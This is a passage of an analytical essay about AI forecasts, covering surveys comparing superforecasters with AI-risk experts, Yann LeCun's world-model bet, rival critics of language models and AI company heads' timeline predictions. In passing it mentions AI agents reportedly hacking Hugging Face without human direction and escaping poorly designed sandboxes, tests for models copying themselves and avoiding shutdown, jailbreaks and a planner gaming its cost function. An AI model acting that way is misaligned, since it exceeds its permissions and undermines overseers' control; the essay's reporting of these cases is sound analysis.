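The median forecaster overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench Verified, but underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because OpenAI announced o3's much higher score while people were still answering. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

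The largest error was on revenue, which the median forecaster underestimated by almost half. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this was not the main cause. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple. The companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion a year, so tripling would have brought it to about $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold. Forecasters' 80% confidence ranges contained the true revenue only 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks. People who expected AI to transform the world within a few years also underestimated revenue.

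Some forecasters tried to account for companies' incentives when predicting Cybench scores. They reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. The published scores still rose well above the median forecast.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group made bolder forecasts, but the second scored slightly better on the five benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

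However, the comparison included few real sceptics. Half of all the forecasters expected these machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected them by 2040.

People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that the most powerful AI is decades away. They differ in an important way over how much progress towards such a system a higher benchmark score indicates. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

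### Sceptics and worried experts look for a test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why its participants had changed their minds so little. It brought 22 people together for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work jointly on a study. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises them.

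Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI or its risks. The 11 worried participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

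Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In the institute's example, a worried participant starts at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened. If it did not, the estimate would rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 25%. A sceptic starting at 1% might name a different event that would raise the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it did not.

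The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them narrowed by about a fifth, but many participants did not credit the debate for their change of mind. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

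One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5%. A small reduction was likely because, as the researchers point out, if one question could be expected to settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

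Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, not far below the worried group's 40%.

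In this study, people with almost the same long-range forecast of AI's abilities reached opposite safety judgements. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

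The definition of catastrophe accounts for some of the gap. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that most of the AI takeovers he worries about would leave many people alive and the economy growing. With a milder definition, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times as high as before. The other group's median was 32%, so the gap was still very large.

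The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. The disagreement outlasted weeks of shared reading and discussion, which makes a difference in knowledge a less likely explanation too, unless some expertise is hard to pass on in conversation. Selection certainly contributed to the disagreement, since the institute chose the participants for their opposing opinions.

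### The argument from motivated reasoning

Some commentators think self-interest shapes the worried experts' views. In the forum thread *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant claims that AI safety workers have a "giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger, because their jobs depend on it. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also suggests that motivated reasoning and a general foreboding about the future contribute to the worry.

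David Mathers, a superforecaster who worked on the XPT, made a more careful version of the argument in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Mathers argued that it is flattering for AI safety researchers to believe they are right, because that would make them some of the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. Superforecasters may have biases too, Mathers accepts, but the two groups' incentives seem to Mathers far from equal. Mathers therefore treats the worried experts' failure to persuade clever people with good records as a warning sign about the experts' arguments.

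Alex Lawsen, who took part in the collaboration, replied that the institute had picked these superforecasters because they thought the risk was low, so their resistance was weak evidence about superforecasters in general. Mathers agreed but noted that the XPT had not chosen its superforecasters this way, and that debate had hardly changed their views either. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts among the sceptics, thought the result was still somewhat informative, because the sceptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

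Superforecasters may have more to lose than Mathers suggests. Their reputation rests on a method that starts from how often similar things have happened before, and giving an unprecedented disaster a high probability would mean admitting that this method can fail on the most important question.

A participant in the *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* thread objected that incentives could explain low estimates of AI risk just as well as high ones, since AI developers have a stake too. The same argument would apply to experts on nuclear war or climate change, whose careers depend on those dangers. This reply shows that a motive alone is weak evidence of bias, but not that the worried experts are unbiased.

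Selection could also create the gap. Another participant in the thread suggested that people who think the risk is above 1% may become safety researchers, and that forecasters who come to agree may leave forecasting to join them. The remaining forecasters would then be less worried about AI risk. The thread also mentions Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the XPT's superforecasters did, so good forecasters do not all think the risk is tiny.

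The wording of the question could matter more than either group's incentives. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, people asked for a percentage put the risk of extinction at 5%, while people asked for odds put it at 1 in 15 million. XPT participants had seen a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them around 5%. The blogger titotal suggests that the experts stayed close to those figures while the superforecasters were more willing to depart from them. One of the institute's staff expected the wording to have less effect on participants, who were more used to probabilities. But it changed the public's answer by a factor of 750,000, while the gap between experts and superforecasters was only about tenfold.

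The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest a version of the bias explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in which people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. If so, forecasts for more distant dates should be more extreme. The participants most convinced of AI risk did make unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long-term risk from AI.

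Both findings also have innocent explanations. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to make extreme forecasts for the next two years. And people whose friends and colleagues are mostly worried about AI could easily overestimate how common that worry is. The proposed mechanism would also affect the superforecasters, since they won't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100 either. It could explain why neither group changed its mind, but it gives no reason to think that the worried experts were wrong rather than the superforecasters.

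## Yann LeCun and others who bet against large language models

The forecasting contests compared experts with superforecasters, but didn't compare people who had bet on different approaches to AI. LeCun is the clearest individual case because his timeline forecast and safety judgement both fit his research bet. He works on world models, expects large language models to fall out of use within a few years, and does not fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He has explained his reasons in public since 2022, so we can check whether he held each view before he had a stake in it.

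### The case for world models

LeCun's argument begins with how much a young child sees. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model takes in from text. He repeated the comparison with different numbers at Davos in January 2025, according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*.

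| | March 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours in the first four years | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual data (bytes) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Language model's training text (bytes) | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Ratio | about 50 | about 1 |

LeCun had cut his estimate of the optic nerve's data rate tenfold, and language models were training on several times more text. The child no longer had a data advantage, but LeCun still concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. His conclusion therefore can't depend on the child seeing more data. A better version of the argument is that people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as that a cup falls when you let go of it. This version is weaker against models that also train on images and video.

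A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's example in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview on the blog of an investor in his company, is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not which way. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on details that can't be predicted.

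LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains. Suppose *x* is a video clip and *y* is the clip that follows it. Encoder networks turn each clip into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the numbers for *y* from those for *x*. The encoders can drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the direction of the pen's fall, and keep the fact that it falls.

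This can lead to *collapse*, in which the encoders give every clip the same numbers, so the predictor is always right but the system learns nothing. One remedy is to add a penalty during training when the numbers vary too little from clip to clip.

The last step is planning. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
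2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores those states, with a lower score for better ones.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the cost, carries out the first one and starts again.

The system can plan at several levels. In the Harvard slides, someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris plans to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that such a system can estimate how well an action would turn out without taking it, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, usually depends on trying actions out.

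Parts of this design work. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of a 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model enabled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the researchers had collected no data from the robots there. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, cites work suggesting that models plan better when they predict abstract representations instead of pixels. But LeCun and his collaborators did much of the research on JEPA, and moving objects with a robot arm is far from human-level intelligence.

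### Which came first, the view or the stake

| Date | LeCun's position | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| February and June 2022 | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Learning world models is one of the main challenges for AI |
| March 2024 | Same | Language models are "doomed" |
| January 2025 | Same | They have three to five years left |
| November 2025 | Announces that he is leaving Meta | His new company will continue the same research |
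| April 2026 | Chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion | It is "complete BS" that language models will reach human level |
| October 2026 | Same | He has "zero concerns" about recent incidents involving AI agents |

LeCun proposed his architecture more than three years before he left Meta, so he held his view before he had a stake in AMI Labs. Meta was building and releasing its own language models while it employed him, so if his salary had shaped his forecast, we would expect him to have been more optimistic about them. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reports that LeCun left as Meta was turning further towards language models.

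His intellectual stake is much older. LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on learning from video for over 15 years and had been "essentially failing the first 10" because he was trying to predict pixels. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. He had concentrated on video because he believed "if we can do video, we can do everything".

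This history fits both explanations, bias and knowledge. Someone who has spent 15 years on video has a reason to see the success of text as a detour. But LeCun also knows from long experience that predicting every detail of a video is a poor way to learn about the world. It is unclear how much we can infer about the limits of language models from a failure with video.

The dates do less to rule out a financial motive for LeCun's safety judgement than for his forecast, because his lack of concern suited Meta when he worked there and suits AMI Labs now. Meta let anyone download its models, and at Davos LeCun complained that governments had been "brainwashed" about existential risk and were writing rules that would in effect outlaw such releases.

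### How his predictions have turned out

*Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), a repost of a Newsweek interview, reports that LeCun believes language models will be largely obsolete within five years. At Davos he said that in five years nobody "in their right mind" would use one as the central component of an AI system. Both five-year periods end in 2030.

LeCun was much more cautious about his own method. He told Newsweek that it would provide a better approach "if we can make this work within three to five years". His forecast that language models will become obsolete depends on the same condition, because people will only abandon them if they have something better. But he left the condition out of that forecast, which is what we would expect if his bet were influencing his confidence.

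However, LeCun has not promised investors quick success. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He made this modest forecast soon after his company raised its first billion dollars.

Some of his other claims are already possible to score.

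| Claim | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone will never teach a model that an object on a table moves when the table does | January 2022 | Wrong |
| Language models are not good at mathematics | March 2024 | Wrong about what they could become |
| They are not good at using tools such as search engines and databases | March 2024 | Wrong about what they could become |
| They cannot be made factual | March 2024 | Partly right |
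| Human-level AI will not arrive within two years | January 2025 | Probably right, with a month to go |
| Language models will be largely obsolete within five years | April 2025 | Open |

LeCun made the first claim on Lex Fridman's podcast, saying that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Language models could answer such questions by 2023. On mathematics, Anthropic's Claude has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On tools, Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction.

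He was closer to right about factual accuracy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). But it found a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026), so language models can at least learn to decline questions they cannot answer correctly.

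The Harvard slides also contain a mathematical argument that language models cannot be fixed "without a major redesign". If each word or part of a word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of length *n* is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of length 100 would be right 37% of the time, and one of length 1,000 only 0.004%.

LeCun's formula is correct if errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. But a model that notices a mistake can go back, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step so that the model tries again. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. If the formula held, a correct proof of that length would be practically impossible unless the error rate were extremely small.

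LeCun could answer that the redesign has already happened. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). He is partly right, since modern systems combine a language model with search, tools and reinforcement learning. But if every improvement turns a language model into something else, no result could count against his claim. His Davos forecast avoids this problem because it was about language models as the central component, which they still are in the leading systems.

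LeCun's main reply is that mathematics and programming are the easy cases. He told Gamble that language models do well in both because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" in those fields. In the Harvard slides, he had already listed help with writing code as a strength, but mathematics as a weakness. He also wrote in them that predicting the next item works for text and other data made of separate symbols. His theory therefore gave him a reason to expect success in mathematics, but he used it only to explain that success afterwards.

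Robotics is a fairer test because LeCun chose it in advance. In 2022 he asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need so much more training, and in 2024 he said that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes. In October 2026 he still said that robots need a completely new kind of AI to handle tasks they have not trained for.

Even this test may not settle the argument. The V-JEPA 2 researchers connected their model to a language model to answer questions about videos, and a household robot might combine the two in a similar way. Both sides could then claim the credit. To avoid this, they would have to agree beforehand on which part of the robot needs to do the planning.

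### "Zero concerns"

LeCun's safety judgement partly follows from his forecast. At Davos he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because a user can undo their safety training with an unusual prompt. But he said they were not particularly dangerous, because they were "not particularly smart either". Anyone who thinks language models are a dead end has less reason to fear them, so his forecast and safety judgement should not count as two separate signs of bias.

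The models have since become much better at mathematics and at hacking, but LeCun is still not worried. He told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said in Seoul that AI improves gradually, that an AI takeover is science fiction and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

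The last of these is hard to reconcile with his earlier views. In the Harvard slides, he wrote that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown that agents that cannot predict the results of their actions might be dangerous. LeCun tends to stress the risks of language models when he compares them with his own design, and their harmlessness when he argues against slowing AI down. Both positions suit his interests as chairman of AMI Labs.

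They do not strictly contradict each other, though. At Davos he had also said that fine-tuning works up to a point. A system that is hard to control in principle can be safe enough in practice if it is weak or its surroundings are secure. Someone who keeps a conclusion after one of the reasons for it has weakened may be reasoning from motive, or may have had other good reasons all along.

LeCun expects his own systems to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In the 2022 paper, part of the cost module is an *intrinsic cost* that training cannot change. The Harvard slides add *guardrail objectives*, fixed terms that raise the cost of dangerous actions. At Davos he said that changing the prompt could not jailbreak such a system, because it would only produce outputs that satisfy its guardrails.

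This could prevent some of the failures of today's chatbots, but a hard-wired cost can still measure the wrong thing. The cost module gets its picture of the world from the perception module and the world model, which both have to learn. Suppose a guardrail is meant to stop a robot from moving a heavy object towards a person. If the perception module mistakes someone under a blanket for a pile of laundry, the cost stays low and the robot moves the object towards them.

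Writing the cost function is also difficult. To encourage empathy, LeCun suggests that the function could give a low value when the system perceives joy in nearby people. A planner that minimizes that function might make people look joyful instead of making them happy, if that were easier. The 2022 paper leaves such details open, and the robot experiments with V-JEPA 2 tested whether the arms could move objects, not whether guardrails worked. Nobody has built the system LeCun proposes, so his confidence in its safety is a prediction.

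### Hinton and Bengio made the same bet

LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. He told Manyika that the three had worked together to revive interest in neural networks, which they renamed "deep learning". All three staked their careers on neural networks when the idea was unfashionable, and they were right. But according to Forlini, LeCun is now the only one of them who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. So betting on neural networks doesn't by itself lead a researcher to dismiss those risks.

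With only three people, we can't tell how much their employers explain the difference. LeCun worked for Meta until 2025, and Bengio is an academic. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers, but he had already changed his mind and become alarmed while he worked there.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about language models. Hinton has argued that predicting the next word very well requires understanding, while LeCun thinks people mistake fluent text for a sign of intelligence. This explains much, but not all, of their disagreement about how urgent the danger is. LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, and he thinks we should welcome it.

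LeCun and Bengio disagree about how dangerous AI is in general, but each is optimistic about the safety of the approach he is now developing. This fits the allegiance effect, although people also tend to choose projects they already believe in.

A researcher can share LeCun's lack of concern without betting on world models. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning pioneer Michael Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Jordan's research bet is different, since he studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, but it would also lose some of its appeal if a superintelligence were about to take over.

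### Chollet, Sutton and Marcus

Other prominent critics of language models have rival approaches of their own.

| Critic | Favoured approach | What language models lack | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | World models | Understanding of the physical world, planning | Not worried about extinction |
| François Chollet | Program synthesis, in which AI searches for a short program that solves a problem | Ability to handle unfamiliar problems | Argued in 2017 that a runaway "intelligence explosion" was implausible |
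| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Goals, and learning from their own experience | Expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks we should not fear it |
| Gary Marcus | Combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules | Reliable reasoning | Signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models |

Each critic thinks language models lack what his own approach would supply, and they can't all be right. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, while LeCun, in his Harvard slides, advises researchers to abandon it except when a plan goes wrong. But even without bias, selection could produce this match between critics' views and their research, since a researcher who thinks AI lacks something has a good reason to work on it. The critics' safety judgements vary much more, so doubting language models does not commit anyone to a particular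 view of how dangerous AI is.

Chollet's forecasts are easier to track than the others' because he designed tests for them. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so memorising old puzzles should help little. The best-known language models did badly on ARC for years, as Chollet expected.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
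|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from Chollet's post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The early scores on the later tests come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz gives the newest results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

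When o3 did well on his first test, Chollet called it an important and surprising advance, and predicted that the same model might score under 30% on his next one. It scored 3%, so he was right about the weaknesses of an existing model, but those weaknesses did not last. Models took about five years to do well on the first test, while leading models went from under 1% to 79% on the third in eight months.

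Chollet also suggested that o3 worked by searching for programs written in ordinary language, which would make its success partly a success for program synthesis. LeCun similarly remarked that the newest systems are no longer pure language models. Both may be right about how the systems work. But researchers can easily credit a rival's success to their own method, so critics should say beforehand what would count as a success for the rival.

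Marcus came closer to doing this. In 2022 he published an open letter to Elon Musk with five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents did this in 24 days for a proof of about 15,000 pages. That is only one proof, but the prediction now looks very likely to fail. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which, like LeCun's dishwasher, tests AI in the physical world.

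### The perceptron dispute

Researchers with rival methods have written off neural networks too early before. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the *perceptron*, a simple network that learned to sort inputs into two classes. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI based on symbols and rules, replied with the book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

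They proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn certain tasks. One such task is to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network multiplies each input (0 or 1) by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold *t*. Each weight must be greater than *t* for the network to answer yes when only that input is on. *t* must be at least 0 for it to answer no when both inputs are off. The two weights therefore add up to more than *t*, and the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

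A network with an extra layer can solve this problem. Minsky and Papert knew about such networks and called extending the perceptron in this way an important research question, but their "intuitive judgment" was that it would be "sterile". Although their proof was correct, this judgement was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a practical way to train networks with several layers, and today's language models are trained with the same basic method.

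Minsky and Papert had bet on a rival approach, but they also understood the perceptron's limits better than most of its supporters did. Those limits in 1969 were a poor guide to what the method would do after researchers had changed it. This took a long time to become clear, and someone scoring the dispute in 1979 would probably have said that Minsky and Papert had won.

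## Forecasts by the heads of the leading AI companies

The heads of the leading AI companies have bet on building large language models, a bet that LeCun rejects. Forecasting that powerful AI will arrive soon also helps them raise money and recruit staff. Many of their forecasts are for the near future, so some of the dates have already passed. The table covers Amodei, Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

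| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic itself got there 8 to 12 months late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, though true of some engineers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open; some parts have arrived |
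| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70% to 80% confidence) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2027 | Very likely to fail |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | Open |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" (65% chance) | End of 2027 | Open |

### Ninety per cent of the code

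In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in 12 months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, design it and judge whether it was secure.

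Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast was wrong. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code put into use.

| Group | Measure | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers surveyed by Sonar | Code in 2025 that AI wrote or significantly helped with | 42% |
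| Developers surveyed by JetBrains | New code, 2026 | 47% |
| Users of GitHub, a site for sharing code | Proposed changes started by AI agents, September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Google | New code, April 2026 | 75% |

The Sonar and Google figures come from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which warns against averaging such numbers because they cover different people and count different things. For example, everyone in the Sonar survey already used AI at work, which probably raises its figure. The JetBrains result comes from *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). According to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), the agents' share on GitHub was only 17% in March 2026, so it more than doubled in six months.

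The forecast was more accurate at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing the company's filing for its planned share sale, puts the figure for September 2026 above 90%. Anthropic seems to have passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six.

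Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, checked the forecast in October 2025, soon after the deadline. Greenblatt estimated that Claude was writing about 50% of Anthropic's merged code, so Amodei's forecast was about 40 percentage points too high. But a March forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low.

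Greenblatt also scored the forecast as a probability. He takes "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which implies roughly a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of a later date. A sceptic who had given the later date 80% would have assigned a little over twice as much probability to what happened. Greenblatt thinks he would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one *bit*, the forecasters' term for a doubling of probability. He then guessed that Anthropic would need 9 to 15 months in total, which now looks a little optimistic too.

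Amodei's comments after the deadline are better evidence of bias than the forecast itself. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei limited the claim to "many teams". Greenblatt believes only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

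A forecaster can make an honest mistake about the future, but Amodei could have asked his staff for the current figure. Greenblatt suspects that Amodei had a vague impression of the share and described it in a flattering way. He also thinks people often misquote Amodei, for example by dropping the "may" from the 12-month forecast.

By early 2026, Amodei's forecast looked less foolish. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months. Daring Fireball returned to the forecast after a year in *Claim Chowder* (2026), expecting to find it laughable, but concluded that Amodei had mostly been too glib.

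Even if the forecast had come true on time, it would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic itself says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. 金融界 gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, and engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive over one summer.

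METR (2026) applied standard economic formulas to the extra code and estimated that Anthropic's researchers had sped up by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.9. It warns that these estimates may also be too high, because AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and some of the code is for things nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is harder to score because it covers several abilities. At the think tank, Amodei described models that would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, do "anything you can do on a computer" and carry out tasks lasting days, weeks or months.

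In mathematics, AI has already done what Amodei described, since Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in November 2026. It is less clear whether AI can complete tasks as long as those he described. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or between three and four working days. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that METR can check. Large teams of agents have finished much longer projects, such as Axiom Math's conversion of a 15,000-page proof, but humans directed them.

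In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in judgement when it has to set its own goals. Anthropic's evidence of improvement comes from 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in the wrong direction. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly, the result shows that its models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

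No single test will settle the forecast, because Anthropic has not said how many fields count as "many" or whether one job that AI can't do would refute it. Amodei also gave a wider range at the think tank than the company did. He expected such models in "two years, three years, maybe four years", a range that begins in early 2027. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, Anthropic's date will have been wrong, but Amodei could point to an interview in which he allowed until 2029. In October 2025 Greenblatt already worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit such a miss.

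Amodei's later, stricter forecast for software developers will be correct only if AI replaces all of their work by January 2027, but Anthropic itself says that engineers direct Claude and review what it writes.

Anthropic's financial stake has grown since Amodei made his first forecasts. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as saying that the core business plan is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If AI improves slowly, Anthropic's forecast and its business plan will both be wrong.

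### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Hassabis has brought his AGI forecast forward. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. In October he expected it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He has also proposed a demanding test, which is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

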